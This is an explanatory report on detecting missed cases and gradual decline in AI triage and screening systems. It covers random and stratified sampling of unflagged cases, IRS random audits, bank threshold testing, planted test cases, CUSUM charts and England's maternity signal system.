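A steady detection rate can hide a change in what doctors find. A letter about the same Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often without the software, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed despite the matching. But if the software does distract doctors, a hospital that tracked only the detection rate would not notice.

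*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal from one study that is open to other explanations. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken that signal further and are fairly reassuring about experienced doctors who use such software for months or a few years.

These studies are less informative about people who have never worked without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with the software did better in later colonoscopies than those taught conventionally. Bauer's experiment suggests the opposite. The colonoscopy study was retrospective and included only six doctors, and Bauer's participants were solving an artificial puzzle, so neither shows how a new analyst or nurse would develop.

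### When the reports themselves need sorting

Incident reports are a special case because organizations collect them to learn. Software that ranks them badly can hide the lessons of incidents that people noticed.

Organizations sorted incident reports long before AI. Tamuz describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents voluntarily, and pilots who report get limited protection from penalties. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, first judge whether a report matters for safety. They then separate urgent hazards from reports that need closer study. After an accident, they search the database for near accidents in similar conditions, so a report that seemed minor at the time can still become useful.

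Pooling reports nationally also lets analysts recognize a pattern that any single airline might dismiss as an isolated event. In one case, they noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. Better sorting would not have helped, because the analysts had already read the reports and understood the danger.

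A correction can also fail to teach anyone. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who phoned junior doctors about unclear or mistaken prescriptions and kept careful records of the errors they prevented, but the pharmacy never shared those records with the doctors or the people training them. Software that fixes mistakes without telling anyone could have the same effect. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs data science at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, says the authority has received several reports of AI finding a fracture that a radiologist missed. Finding the fracture helps the patient, but the radiologist learns from the mistake only if someone points it out.

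Pennsylvania also shows why reports of harmless incidents are worth keeping. The state requires health facilities to report these incidents, which made up 96% of the more than 300,000 reports it received in 2024. The reports of harmless incidents helped the authority discover that falls around the day of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times.

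Suppose hospitals report 2,000 falls on ordinary days, 40 of them serious, and 200 on the day of discharge, 10 of them serious. Staff who saw only the serious reports would count 40 and 10, and would reasonably worry more about ordinary days. Staff who saw all the reports could work out that 2% of falls on ordinary days cause serious injury, compared with 5% on the day of discharge. A system that ranks reports by harm would put nearly all the falls needed for this comparison at the bottom. Nobody has to read every report in full, but the organization has to keep them all and record when each fall happened.

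Reports of a new kind of incident are harder to find when a classifier has to put every report into a fixed set of categories. It may file a wrong dose suggested by an AI tool under "medication error", where it looks like a familiar problem. An "other" category helps only if the classifier uses it, which is unlikely for a report full of words about drugs and doses.

This failure would barely lower overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 reports, 20 of which describe a new kind of incident. If it is 90% accurate on the rest and misfiles all 20, its overall accuracy is still 89.8%. A test that uses only older reports would not include the new kind.

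Incidents involving AI are fairly new, and existing definitions don't always fit them. Jones asks whether a clinician's rejection of an inappropriate AI recommendation should count as an event. The authority has received few reports involving AI and has published guidance to help facilities make AI's role clear. The low number may mean that AI rarely causes harm, or that staff don't recognize its part in an incident or don't think it worth reporting.

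### Can AI broaden attention instead?

Software can also read reports that people would never have reached. Reading 300,000 reports at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working full time for a year. If 30 of those reports describe an unrecognized hazard and staff read a random 1% of the total, the chance that they see at least one of the 30 is 26%. A language model that read every report and identified 60% of those 30 would find 18.

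Jones expects language models to help in this way. Analysts who search for "workarounds", for example, can't predict every phrase staff might use for one, but a model may recognize the idea in different words. Her team already uses AI to group reports by theme, then refines the groups by hand.

*Artificial intelligence in adaptive strategy creation and implementation* (2025) similarly argues that AI trained on a company's own data can broaden attention to developments inside and outside the company, involve more people in strategy and give faster feedback on whether a plan is working. Like the opposing theory from Balasubramanian and colleagues, this argument is about what AI could do and isn't based on measurements of what companies noticed after adopting it.

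AI narrows what an organization learns only if three conditions hold. First, staff must have been learning from low-ranked cases before the software arrived. A team that never reached the bottom of its queue loses little when software hides it. Second, the software must rank unfamiliar cases low, though it could instead bring them forward because they are unfamiliar. Third, the lessons must not reach the organization some other way, such as through complaints or a colleague at another hospital.

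For AI to broaden attention, it has to find things that nobody knew to ask about. In the example of 30 reports, the model could find 18 only because someone had described the hazard to it. Without that description, it would have the much harder task of detecting that 30 scattered reports had something in common. People also need time to investigate what it finds and enough authority to act, which the analysts who noticed the danger behind the Boeing 757s did not have.

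The same model could lead hospital staff to learn less or more, depending on how the hospital uses it. If it shows them only the 4% of reports that describe serious harm, they will probably learn less about near misses. If the hospital also uses it to search the other 96% for unusual reports, and gives someone a day a week to follow them up, staff could learn more than they did when people read a small sample.

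## How can cases that the system set aside be checked?

An organization can estimate how many serious cases its software misses by examining a random sample of unflagged cases as thoroughly as it examines flagged ones. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so the work is tedious, but it provides outcomes for unflagged cases, which are missing from ordinary triage records.

### Why choose at random?

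In the running example, the system leaves 9,000 cases a month unflagged, and 20 of them are serious. If staff draw 1,000 of these by lottery, each case has a one-in-nine chance of selection, whatever its score. The sample will contain one-ninth of the serious cases on average, or about 2.2, so multiplying the number found by nine gives an unbiased estimate of the total, meaning one that is right on average. The estimate can still be far off in any one month, because finding one serious case gives an estimate of 9 and finding four gives 36.

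A lottery also gives every kind of case some chance of selection, which a fixed threshold does not.

An unknown share of misses lead to complaints. Five complaints a month could mean 20 misses, a quarter of which led to complaints, or 50 misses, a tenth of which did. If complaints double, the software may have gotten worse, or the organization may have made it easier to complain.

Reviewing the cases just below the threshold has a different weakness, which is that it can overstate the total number of misses. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged cases score just below the threshold and include 16 of the 20 misses, while the other 8,000 include four. Staff who review those 1,000 will find most of the misses, which is a good reason to look there. But if they assume the other 8,000 have the same miss rate, they will estimate 144 misses in total instead of 20.

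Staff who look only near the threshold could also overlook a serious decline in the system's performance. Suppose a year later criminals have changed their methods, and 60 serious cases a month that the system used to flag now get very low scores. Monthly misses rise from 20 to 80, but the staff still find 16.

### How many cases?

Let *m* be the share of unflagged cases that are serious. The chance that a random sample of *n* cases includes at least one miss is

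1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*.

At launch, *m* is 20 out of 9,000, or 0.22%. A year later it is 80 out of 9,400, or 0.85%. For a sample of 350 cases, the chances are

- 1 − 0.9978^350 = 54% at launch
- 1 − 0.9915^350 = 95% a year later.

The sample will almost certainly include a miss after the decline, but it will also include one in more than half of the months when nothing has changed, so a single miss is weak evidence that anything has changed. Finding no misses is only mildly reassuring, because a sample of *n* cases without any is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a miss rate of up to about 3/*n*. For 350 cases, that is 0.86%, or 77 misses among 9,000 cases, so the system's sensitivity could be as low as 70%.

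With a larger sample, staff can count the misses and set off an alarm when there are too many. A sample of 1,000 contains an average of 2.2 misses at launch and 8.5 a year later. If λ is this average, the chance of finding exactly *k* misses is approximately

e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!.

Adding up the chances for each possible number gives the following table.

| Misses found in 1,000 cases | At launch | A year later |
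|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 2 or 3 | 47% | 3% |
| 4 or 5 | 16% | 12% |
| 6 or more | 3% | 85% |

If the alarm is set to go off at six or more misses, it will go off falsely in about 3% of months, or roughly once every three years. After the decline, it will go off in about 85% of months.

At launch, staff already review 1,000 flagged cases a month, so the sample doubles their reviews and turns up only about two additional serious cases. An organization that can review only 350 sampled cases a month can combine results over several months, but it will learn about a decline later. It can also choose its sample more efficiently.

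### Looking harder where misses are likelier

In stratified sampling, staff divide the set-aside cases into groups and sample some groups more heavily than others, as Sophos did when it checked its alert filter. They then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The table uses the earlier split between cases just below the threshold and cases with lower scores.

| | Just below threshold | Lower scores | Total |
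|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged cases | 1,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Misses among them | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Cases reviewed | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Misses found, on average | 6.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Weight of each miss found | 2.5 | 13.3 | |
| Estimated misses, on average | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Staff review 400 of the 1,000 cases near the threshold and 600 of the 8,000 others, so they count each miss they find as 2.5 misses in the first group and 13.3 in the second. Without these weights, they would take an average of 6.7 misses in 1,000 reviews and estimate about 60 among all 9,000 cases, three times the true number.

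The estimate now has a standard deviation of about 8.5 misses, compared with 12.6 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 1,900 cases to match that.

The 600 low-scoring cases are also good for detecting the new criminal methods described above. They would contain two or more misses in only 4% of months at launch, but in 94% of months a year later. This works because the new misses have low scores. If the decline happened near the threshold instead, only the other group would show it.

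A review can concentrate too heavily on the likeliest cases. If staff reviewed 900 cases near the threshold and only 100 of the others, each miss found among those 100 would count as 80. Staff would find none there in most months and one in an occasional month, so the standard deviation would rise to about 18, worse than with simple random sampling.

Sampling covers only the records an organization keeps. Staff can sample alerts that the software closed automatically, but activity excluded by a detection rule never generates an alert. To check these exclusions, a security team would have to sample the underlying activity logs.

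### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has one of the longest-running schemes of this kind. It chooses most audits by the risk of error, but its National Research Program also audits a stratified random sample of tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas ordinary audits focus on specific issues. The IRS uses the results to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay on time, find new kinds of error and update the formula it uses to select ordinary audits.

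The burden on honest taxpayers has been controversial for decades. The IRS tried to limit it in the first program. According to *Tax Administration*, a 2003 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, IRS staff first gathered data from inside and outside the agency and then decided whether each return needed an audit. The IRS hoped to handle many cases without a meeting, but *National Research Program*, a short law-journal report, states that the agency selected nearly 90% of 46,007 returns for face-to-face audits and accepted only 5.5% as accurate without one.

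Complaints had helped end an earlier program of random audits in the 1990s. A House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people's expenses, but the proposal failed and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits. According to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024), the IRS could then no longer update its selection formulas, so it probably audited more honest people and collected less money. The service, an independent office within the IRS, wants Congress to pay people whose random audits don't change what they owe. It also suggests waiving any extra tax that a random audit reveals, except in cases of fraud, partly because people might then be more open with the auditor.

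Compensation seems fair, since these taxpayers bear the burden of providing information that benefits everyone. A waiver is harder to justify to someone who owed the same amount and had to pay it after an ordinary audit.

Budget limits have since shrunk the program. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to about 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2017. All else equal, the drop from 14,200 to 4,000 would almost double the margin of error. The sample shrank even more for some groups. It used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500.

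The IRS has tried to learn more from the smaller sample by using AI to choose it. For tax year 2021, a model grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of error. The IRS then selected 1,500 returns at random from these groups, with every return having some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because the model expected a large change in tax. Checking these 2,500 is likely to recover more money, but the results alone cannot show how common errors are among other returns.

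The IRS dropped its old sampling method after tax year 2019, before it had fully evaluated the new one. It has since documented much of how the new method's models work and written an evaluation plan. But according to GAO's list of recommendations, work on a process for validating the models was on hold in May 2025 because of competing priorities.

### Combining random and targeted audits

Random audits find less money than targeted ones, so Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both. They simulated audit selection using random audits of returns from 2006 to 2014, for which they already knew the results. For each tax year, a method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the outcomes a year late, as the IRS often does.

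Their new method, adaptive bin sampling, works in steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions.
3. It picks a group by a lottery that favours the riskier ones, then picks a return at random from within the group.
4. It weights each result by one divided by that return's chance of selection.

A return with a 20% chance of selection represents five returns in the estimate, and one with a 1% chance represents 100. This is stratified sampling with the strata redrawn every year. The researchers can set a minimum chance of selection for each group so that a few unlikely selections do not dominate the estimate.

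| How the method chose returns | Extra tax found | Average error in estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

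The estimate in the table is the average amount by which taxpayers understate their tax. Pure targeting found the most money, but its estimate was consistently off by about a sixth. Adaptive bin sampling found 7% less money and almost eliminated the average error.

The unbiased method's estimates varied much more. In a single run, its estimate would typically be off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the mostly targeted method, which used a model to produce its estimate. An organization that wants one good guess might reasonably prefer the model. But a model's bias does not shrink as results accumulate over the years, and the organization cannot measure that bias without some random cases for comparison. The Henderson team also considers it unacceptable for many public agencies to use estimates that are not guaranteed to be unbiased.

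The last column helps answer the objection that random audits burden innocent people. Just over half of the random audits, and more than a third of the targeted ones, led to a change of less than $200, which the researchers counted as no change. Honest taxpayers face audits under either system, but random audits make it possible to improve the selection formula, which reduces how many of them are audited.

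### Testing below a bank's threshold

Banks that monitor transactions for money laundering use "below-the-line testing" to check unflagged cases. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, describes it as sampling transactions and customers that fell just under the threshold and checking whether any should have raised an alert. If many should have, the bank has reason to lower the threshold.

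Regulators encourage such checks. New York State's rule on transaction monitoring, as published by Justia, lists testing before and after a program goes into use, and a written record of its thresholds and the assumptions behind them. *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016), by the law firm WilmerHale, says the list also includes continuing analysis of the thresholds. It also says that, after industry comments, the state stopped treating the listed features as strict requirements.

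A bank with too few investigators has a reason to conclude that its alert threshold is low enough, because a lower one would create alerts that its staff don't have time to read. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) reports that regulators have taken action against institutions that let the number of available staff determine their test results.

Testing transactions near a threshold is a sensible way to set it, but like the near-threshold review described earlier, it would miss a laundering scheme whose transactions all look ordinary. It would also have missed TD Bank's largest gap, which was in transactions that the software never monitored. A modest random sample of all transactions, including the unmonitored types, would have made that gap hard to overlook, although finding the laundering itself might have taken a very large sample.

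### When reviewers miss things too

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognize every serious case they examine. If they recognize only 70%, the average number found a year after launch falls from 8.5 to about 6, and the chance of setting off the alarm in any month falls from 85% to about 55%.

Tax audits show how large this problem can be. From a sample of audits, the IRS estimated that examiners would have found $145 billion a year in tax that individuals failed to report for 2014 to 2016 if they had audited everyone. GAO reports that the estimate rose to $278 billion after the IRS adjusted for errors that examiners had probably missed. If the higher estimate is right, line-by-line audits by trained staff found only about half of the unreported tax. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. It may be too low if no examiner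 detects certain kinds of evasion.

An independent second reading can reveal part of what the first reader missed. Suppose two reviewers examine the same cases without seeing each other's conclusions. The first finds eight serious cases, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's cases, so if the two work independently, the second probably found about half of all the serious cases, which suggests a total of 12. Together the reviewers found 10, so they missed about two.

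The true number is probably higher, because cases that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. In breast screening, both radiologists can miss a cancer that barely shows on the image, and the screening program learns of it only if it appears later as an interval cancer. Second readers with different training may help. In an IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems.

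Second reading also takes a lot of work, which is why the large reduction in reading work in the MASAI trial was attractive. An organization can avoid much of that work by giving a second reader only a random part of the sample.

Reviewers who know that a case comes from the low-risk pile may also look less carefully, and the low-prevalence effect makes them more likely to miss the few serious ones. The organization can reduce both problems by hiding the scores and mixing the sample into the ordinary queue. In the running example, a queue of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged cases contains about 182 serious ones, or one in 11, compared with one in 450 in the unflagged pile. Experienced staff may still guess which cases were unflagged, because many harmless cases are easy to recognize.

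### Planted test cases

Airports use planted cases to estimate how often their X-ray screeners miss bombs, because opening random bags would almost never turn up a bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images contain a fictional threat. After the screener responds, or fails to, the system reveals the test image, and the airport adds the result to the screener's record.

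The airport knows the right answer for every planted image, so it gets a result immediately. If screeners catch 80 of 100, their detection rate for such images is 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Managers can compare rates for different threats, or for the beginning and end of a shift. Anthropic used the same idea to test how often people approved dangerous commands from its coding agent.

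Planted cases can also correct an estimate from a random sample. Suppose an organization randomly samples 1,000 of its 9,000 unflagged cases and hides 20 known serious cases among them. Reviewers catch 14 of the 20 and also find two serious cases that the system missed. Since reviewers seem to catch about 70% of serious cases, the sample probably contained about three that the system missed (2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.9), which implies about 26 among all 9,000. The correction is rough because 20 planted cases are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. The additional serious cases may also keep reviewers more alert, so their detection rate may be lower on days without planted cases.

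The point where the case enters determines what such a test measures. An image inserted at the screener's display tests only the screener. To test triage software, an organization has to insert the case before the software assigns a score. A security team can do this by staging a harmless attack on its own network. Sending a hospital's emergency team to a fictional patient would be unsafe, so the hospital can instead run old records through a separate copy of the software.

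Someone has to think of each planted case, so planted cases can't test for kinds of threat that nobody has imagined. Suppose staff catch 90% of planted cases, but one in five real serious cases is of a new kind that they never recognize. Their true detection rate would be 72%, and planting more familiar cases would still give a result of 90%. A random sample can include the new kind, so it is better for finding out what the software overlooks, although a reviewer still has to recognize the threat. Planted cases are better for measuring how vigilant staff are.

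### When the answer takes years

A reviewer can often tell within minutes that a security alert was harmless, but can't know today whether a child will need to go into care within two years. For cases like the second, the organization can record reviewers' judgements on a random sample now and follow those same cases until the outcomes are known. It can use the judgements as an early estimate and learn later how far to trust them.

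An organization that relies only on final outcomes can miss many more cases before it detects a problem. If each outcome takes a year to arrive, an organization whose misses have risen from 20 to 80 a month will miss another 960 cases before it has the evidence, 720 more than at the original rate.

Tax audits are slow in this way. Complete results for 2019 returns were still not available in October 2023. In October 2024, the IRS estimated that the tax gap for 2022 was $696 billion, but the estimate relied partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS adjusted the old results to match 2022 filing patterns, which can account for changes in who files or how much they earn, but not fully for a method of evasion that became common after 2016.

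The IRS planned an update for fall 2025 and then delayed it. Johnson, who started the IRS's current research program, argues that the agency should keep to its schedule while it reviews its methods, because policymakers need a baseline to judge the effects of recent changes in tax law and staffing. Organizations that use triage software also need a baseline. If they start sampling only when they suspect a decline, they will have no earlier miss rate for comparison.

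## How can a slow decline be told from chance?

With a baseline, an organization knows how many misses to expect in its monthly sample, but the actual count varies by chance. In the running example, staff review 1,000 random unflagged cases a month and find 2.2 misses on average, and the alarm described earlier goes off at six. Five misses a month for three months in a row would not set it off, although the chance of at least five in each of three months is only about 1 in 2,600 if nothing has changed.

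A fixed monthly limit is slow to catch drift because it tests each month separately. Lowering the limit to five would not solve this, because it would cause a false alarm about once every 14 months.

### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, keeps a running total. Each month, staff add the number of misses they found and subtract a fixed "reference value", *k*. If the result is below zero, they set the total to zero, so that a good year can't offset a later decline:

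new total = max(0, old total + misses found − *k*).

The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold.

The reference value depends on the size of decline the organization wants to catch. If μ₀ is the expected monthly count and μ₁ is the count after such a decline, the formula, as given in NHS England's *Annex 4*, is

*k* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (ln μ₁ − ln μ₀).

For a doubling, this simplifies to μ₀ / ln 2. With 2.2 misses expected, *k* is 2.2 / 0.693, or about 3.2. Counts above 3.2 are more likely if misses have doubled than if they haven't, and counts below 3.2 are less likely.

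Suppose the sample finds 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 misses in five successive months, and the organization has set the threshold at 5.

| Month | Misses found | Minus 3.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 6.2 |

The total passes the threshold in the fifth month, although no month reached six misses.

When the target is a doubling, a total of *S* means that the counts since the total was last zero are 2^*S* times as likely if misses have doubled as if they have stayed the same. A threshold of 5 therefore requires a ratio of 32 to 1, and the total of 6.2 represents about 74 to 1.

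### False alarms or delay

A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The table compares two CUSUM thresholds with two fixed monthly limits. It assumes that misses suddenly double from 20 to 40 a month, which reduces sensitivity from 90% to 80%. All times are averages.

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more misses in one month | 3 years | 3.6 months |
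| CUSUM above 3 | 4 years | 3.4 months |
| Seven or more misses in one month | 11 years | 6.4 months |
| CUSUM above 5 | 18 years | 5.0 months |

Each CUSUM rule does better on both measures than the monthly limit listed above it, modestly at the lower threshold and by more at the higher one. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 3 to 5 delays the detection of a doubling by another 1.6 months, during which the software misses about 32 more serious cases than it would have at the old rate. It also spares the organization several false alarms over the years. The delay could be worth accepting if each alarm starts an expensive investigation, but not if an alarm only prompts someone to review a few hundred more cases.

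A chart designed to catch a doubling is slow to catch a smaller increase. If misses rose by half, to 30 a month, the chart with a threshold of 5 would take more than a year on average to detect the increase. An organization that cares about a decline this small can use a reference value of 2.7, but then it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

The baseline may also be wrong. A year of samples at launch would contain about 26 misses, so chance could easily make the estimate 20% too low or too high. If the true average were 2.64 a month instead of 2.2, the chart with a threshold of 5 would give a false alarm about every five years instead of every 18. An estimate that was too high would make false alarms rarer but delay a real one.

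### England's maternity signal system

England's National Health Service (NHS) uses a CUSUM chart in its Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) to look for declining safety in maternity units. The NHS built MOSS after an investigation led by Bill Kirkup into maternity deaths and injuries in East Kent recommended a way to separate signals from noise. MOSS launched in November 2025 and is in use across England, according to a minister's answer from June 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Investigation into East Kent Maternity Services*. The UK government's *World-first AI system to warn of NHS patient safety concerns* presents MOSS as the start of a wider AI warning system, but the maternity chart uses the same kind of arithmetic as the running example.

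MOSS first counted stillbirths from 37 weeks of pregnancy and deaths within 28 days among babies born at or after 37 weeks. NHS England's *Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS) transparency notice*, last edited in July 2026, adds moderate or severe brain injury from lack of oxygen to the list. Poor care during labour can cause all three, and they are less likely than deaths of premature babies to result from a condition that staff could not have treated. MOSS does not monitor triage software, but it is a useful model because hospitals record these outcomes regardless of how urgent staff judged the mother's case to be.

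For each unit, the system multiplies the national rate of these events by the unit's number of births to get an expected count, then checks for a doubling. Suppose a unit expects three events a year, or 0.25 a month. The reference value is 0.36, so a month with one death raises the total by 0.64 and a month with none lowers it by 0.36. One death followed by two months without any leaves the total about where it began. Several deaths close together move it towards a signal.

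NHS England describes an amber signal as a 95% chance that the increase is real and a red signal as a 99% chance. After either signal, the unit's leaders have eight working days to complete a "critical safety check" of how the labour ward is operating and get an executive's approval. A red signal also requires someone from outside the hospital trust to challenge the findings. Leaders must practise the check at least once a year. The data refresh daily and the system emails staff automatically, so staff don't have to spot the increase on a chart themselves.

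The percentages are misleading, however. NHS England sets the amber threshold so that a unit with no increase signals after 20 periods on average, and the red threshold so that it signals after 100. These thresholds control how often a safe unit signals, but the chance that a signal is real also depends on how many units have worsened. Suppose the periods are months, and 5 of 100 units have doubled their rate while the other 95 match the national average. Over six months, those 95 would produce nearly 30 amber signals. Even if all five worsening units signalled once, only about one signal in seven would be real.

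False signals may still be acceptable, since each requires only a short check and the harm at stake is a baby's death. NHS England's *Annex 5* compares the system to a smoke alarm, accepts that some checks will find no problem, and says testing has shown that MOSS does not signal too often. But staff who find nothing in several checks could learn to treat the next one as a formality.

NHS England also chose not to adjust the counts for ethnicity, deprivation or babies' congenital conditions, so some specialist hospitals may signal more often simply because they care for sicker babies. It reasoned that an adjustment could hide poor care in these cases.

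### What happened in East Kent

NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* reports that MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious failures later came to light. That is encouraging, but a fair test would also count how often the system would have signalled at units without such failures.

East Kent's *Board of Directors (BoD) Assurance Report* (Smith, 2026) describes an amber MOSS signal in January 2026 that related to a termination after the diagnosis of a genetic abnormality. The data MOSS then used could not separate terminations from other stillbirths, although the national team expected a planned new data source to fix this. On 18 March, a stillbirth triggered a red signal. A rapid review the same day found no significant concern or gap in care.

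Six months later, an independent review of the trust's stillbirths between June 2025 and March 2026 reached a much more worrying conclusion. It found that eight babies might have survived with better care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS admits 'failing families' over stillbirths* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report. Failings in care had probably affected the outcome in four of these cases and might have contributed in the other four. The review also found recurring weaknesses in triage, the monitoring of babies before birth, escalation and organizational learning.

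The rapid review was not necessarily wrong, because the March death may not have been one of the eight. Some of the eight may have died before 37 weeks, too early for MOSS to count them. But a same-day review of one death is unlikely to reveal a weakness that recurs across many. A CUSUM alarm results from a series of events, so it makes sense to examine the whole series.

The trust also had other evidence that outcomes were getting worse. Its stillbirth rate rose from 3.04 per 1,000 in September 2025 (East Kent Hospitals, 2025) to 4.09 in January 2026, when it was above the national comparison figure. The trust had arranged the independent review before the March signal, so it is hard to credit MOSS with uncovering the failings. One trust's experience also can't show how well the system works nationally. Counts of all signals and of the problems staff found after them would be much more informative.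 NHS England has promised a public report twice a year.

NHS England's *Annex 3* explains that the running total resets after a red signal so that the chart can detect another increase quickly. The reset doesn't mean the unit has solved the problem. A second chart, which shows the cumulative number of events above expectation, doesn't reset, so staff can still see the longer history.

### When the baseline moves

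MOSS takes its national rate from a rolling three-year average and recalculates the thresholds every January. If care gets worse everywhere, the average gets worse too.

Suppose the rate of deaths and injuries rises by 10% a year in every unit. After eight years, it has more than doubled. But each unit's baseline is the average of its previous three years, which rises too, so the rate stays only 21% above baseline, far short of the doubling the chart is designed to detect. A fixed baseline would show the full increase.

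A shared decline is a realistic possibility. Nuffield Trust's *Is England making progress to improve maternity care?* (2026) says that people once saw failures in maternity care as isolated incidents at a few hospitals, but national reviews now describe them as systemic and widespread. National rates can also rise. MBRRACE-UK, which tracks baby deaths, reports that newborn deaths, including those of premature babies, increased in England in 2022.

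The national comparison can also hide a decline in a good unit. If a unit's rate starts at half the national average and then doubles, the unit still looks no worse than average.

NHS England considered a fixed baseline but decided it would become outdated as the number of births changed. That argument isn't entirely convincing, because the expected count is the national rate multiplied by a unit's births, and the NHS could fix the rate while updating the births. A stronger argument against a fixed baseline is that the rate becomes too lenient if care improves. The rolling average also changes more gradually than a one-year average would, so a new baseline is less likely to erase a past signal.

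An organization can use both kinds of comparison, with one chart comparing a unit with recent national performance and another comparing it with its own rate in a fixed period. The same applies to triage software. If the organization in the running example updates its expected 2.2 misses every year, it may come to accept a decline, as the team whose target followed its recent results did. It should keep the launch figure on the chart even if it adds a newer one.

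### When alerts change the outcomes

These charts assume that the software's prediction does not affect the recorded outcome. This is false when an alert leads staff to prevent the harm it predicted, which makes precision look too low. Treatment can also make negative predictive value look too high, if some patients the model rated low-risk stay well only because a doctor treated them anyway.

Monitoring only patients who did not receive the extra treatment is not a reliable solution, because most of them have low scores and the mix of scores changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. The chart could then raise an alarm when the model is working as well as before, or miss a decline. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapts CUSUM to avoid this problem by comparing untreated patients who have the same score.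 If 30% of untreated patients with a score of 30% used to become ill, the chart tests whether 30% still do.

This works if either of two assumptions holds:

- **Treatment depends only on recorded information.** Among patients with the same score and the same other recorded facts, doctors' decisions have nothing to do with who would become ill without treatment.
- **Doctors' selection stays constant.** They may use information that isn't in the records, such as how a patient looks, but this always makes untreated patients differ from the rest by the same amount.

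Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would become ill without treatment. Doctors spot and treat some of the sickest, so only 20% of the untreated patients become ill. The constant-selection assumption is that this 10-point gap stays the same. If it does, a later rise to 28% among untreated patients means that the whole group's risk without treatment has risen to 38%. Staff don't need to know the size of the gap to detect the rise, because it cancels out when they compare one period with another.

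But the gap might change just when the model starts to fail. Doctors who notice more bad predictions may rely more on their own observations and treat more of the patients whose risk the model underestimates. Fewer of the untreated patients then become ill, which makes the decline harder to detect. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, the chart's chance of detecting a change dropped by 30%, though they considered that scenario unlikely in practice.

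Heavy trust in the model can also delay detection. The researchers compared simulated doctors who ignored the model, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who trusted the model heavily, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below. When the change mainly affected the patients at highest risk, heavy trust delayed detection substantially, because doctors treated almost all of these patients and the chart included few untreated ones. When the change was equally large among low-risk patients, trust made little difference and may even have sped up detection.

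Over-trust interferes less with finding misses, because patients the software doesn't flag usually don't get extra treatment. If their risk increases, that should appear in the records, provided the hospital learns of the resulting illness. Over-trust mostly hides changes among flagged patients, such as a growing number who would have been fine without treatment. To find those changes, a hospital may need to withhold the model's recommendation for some randomly chosen patients, where that is ethical.

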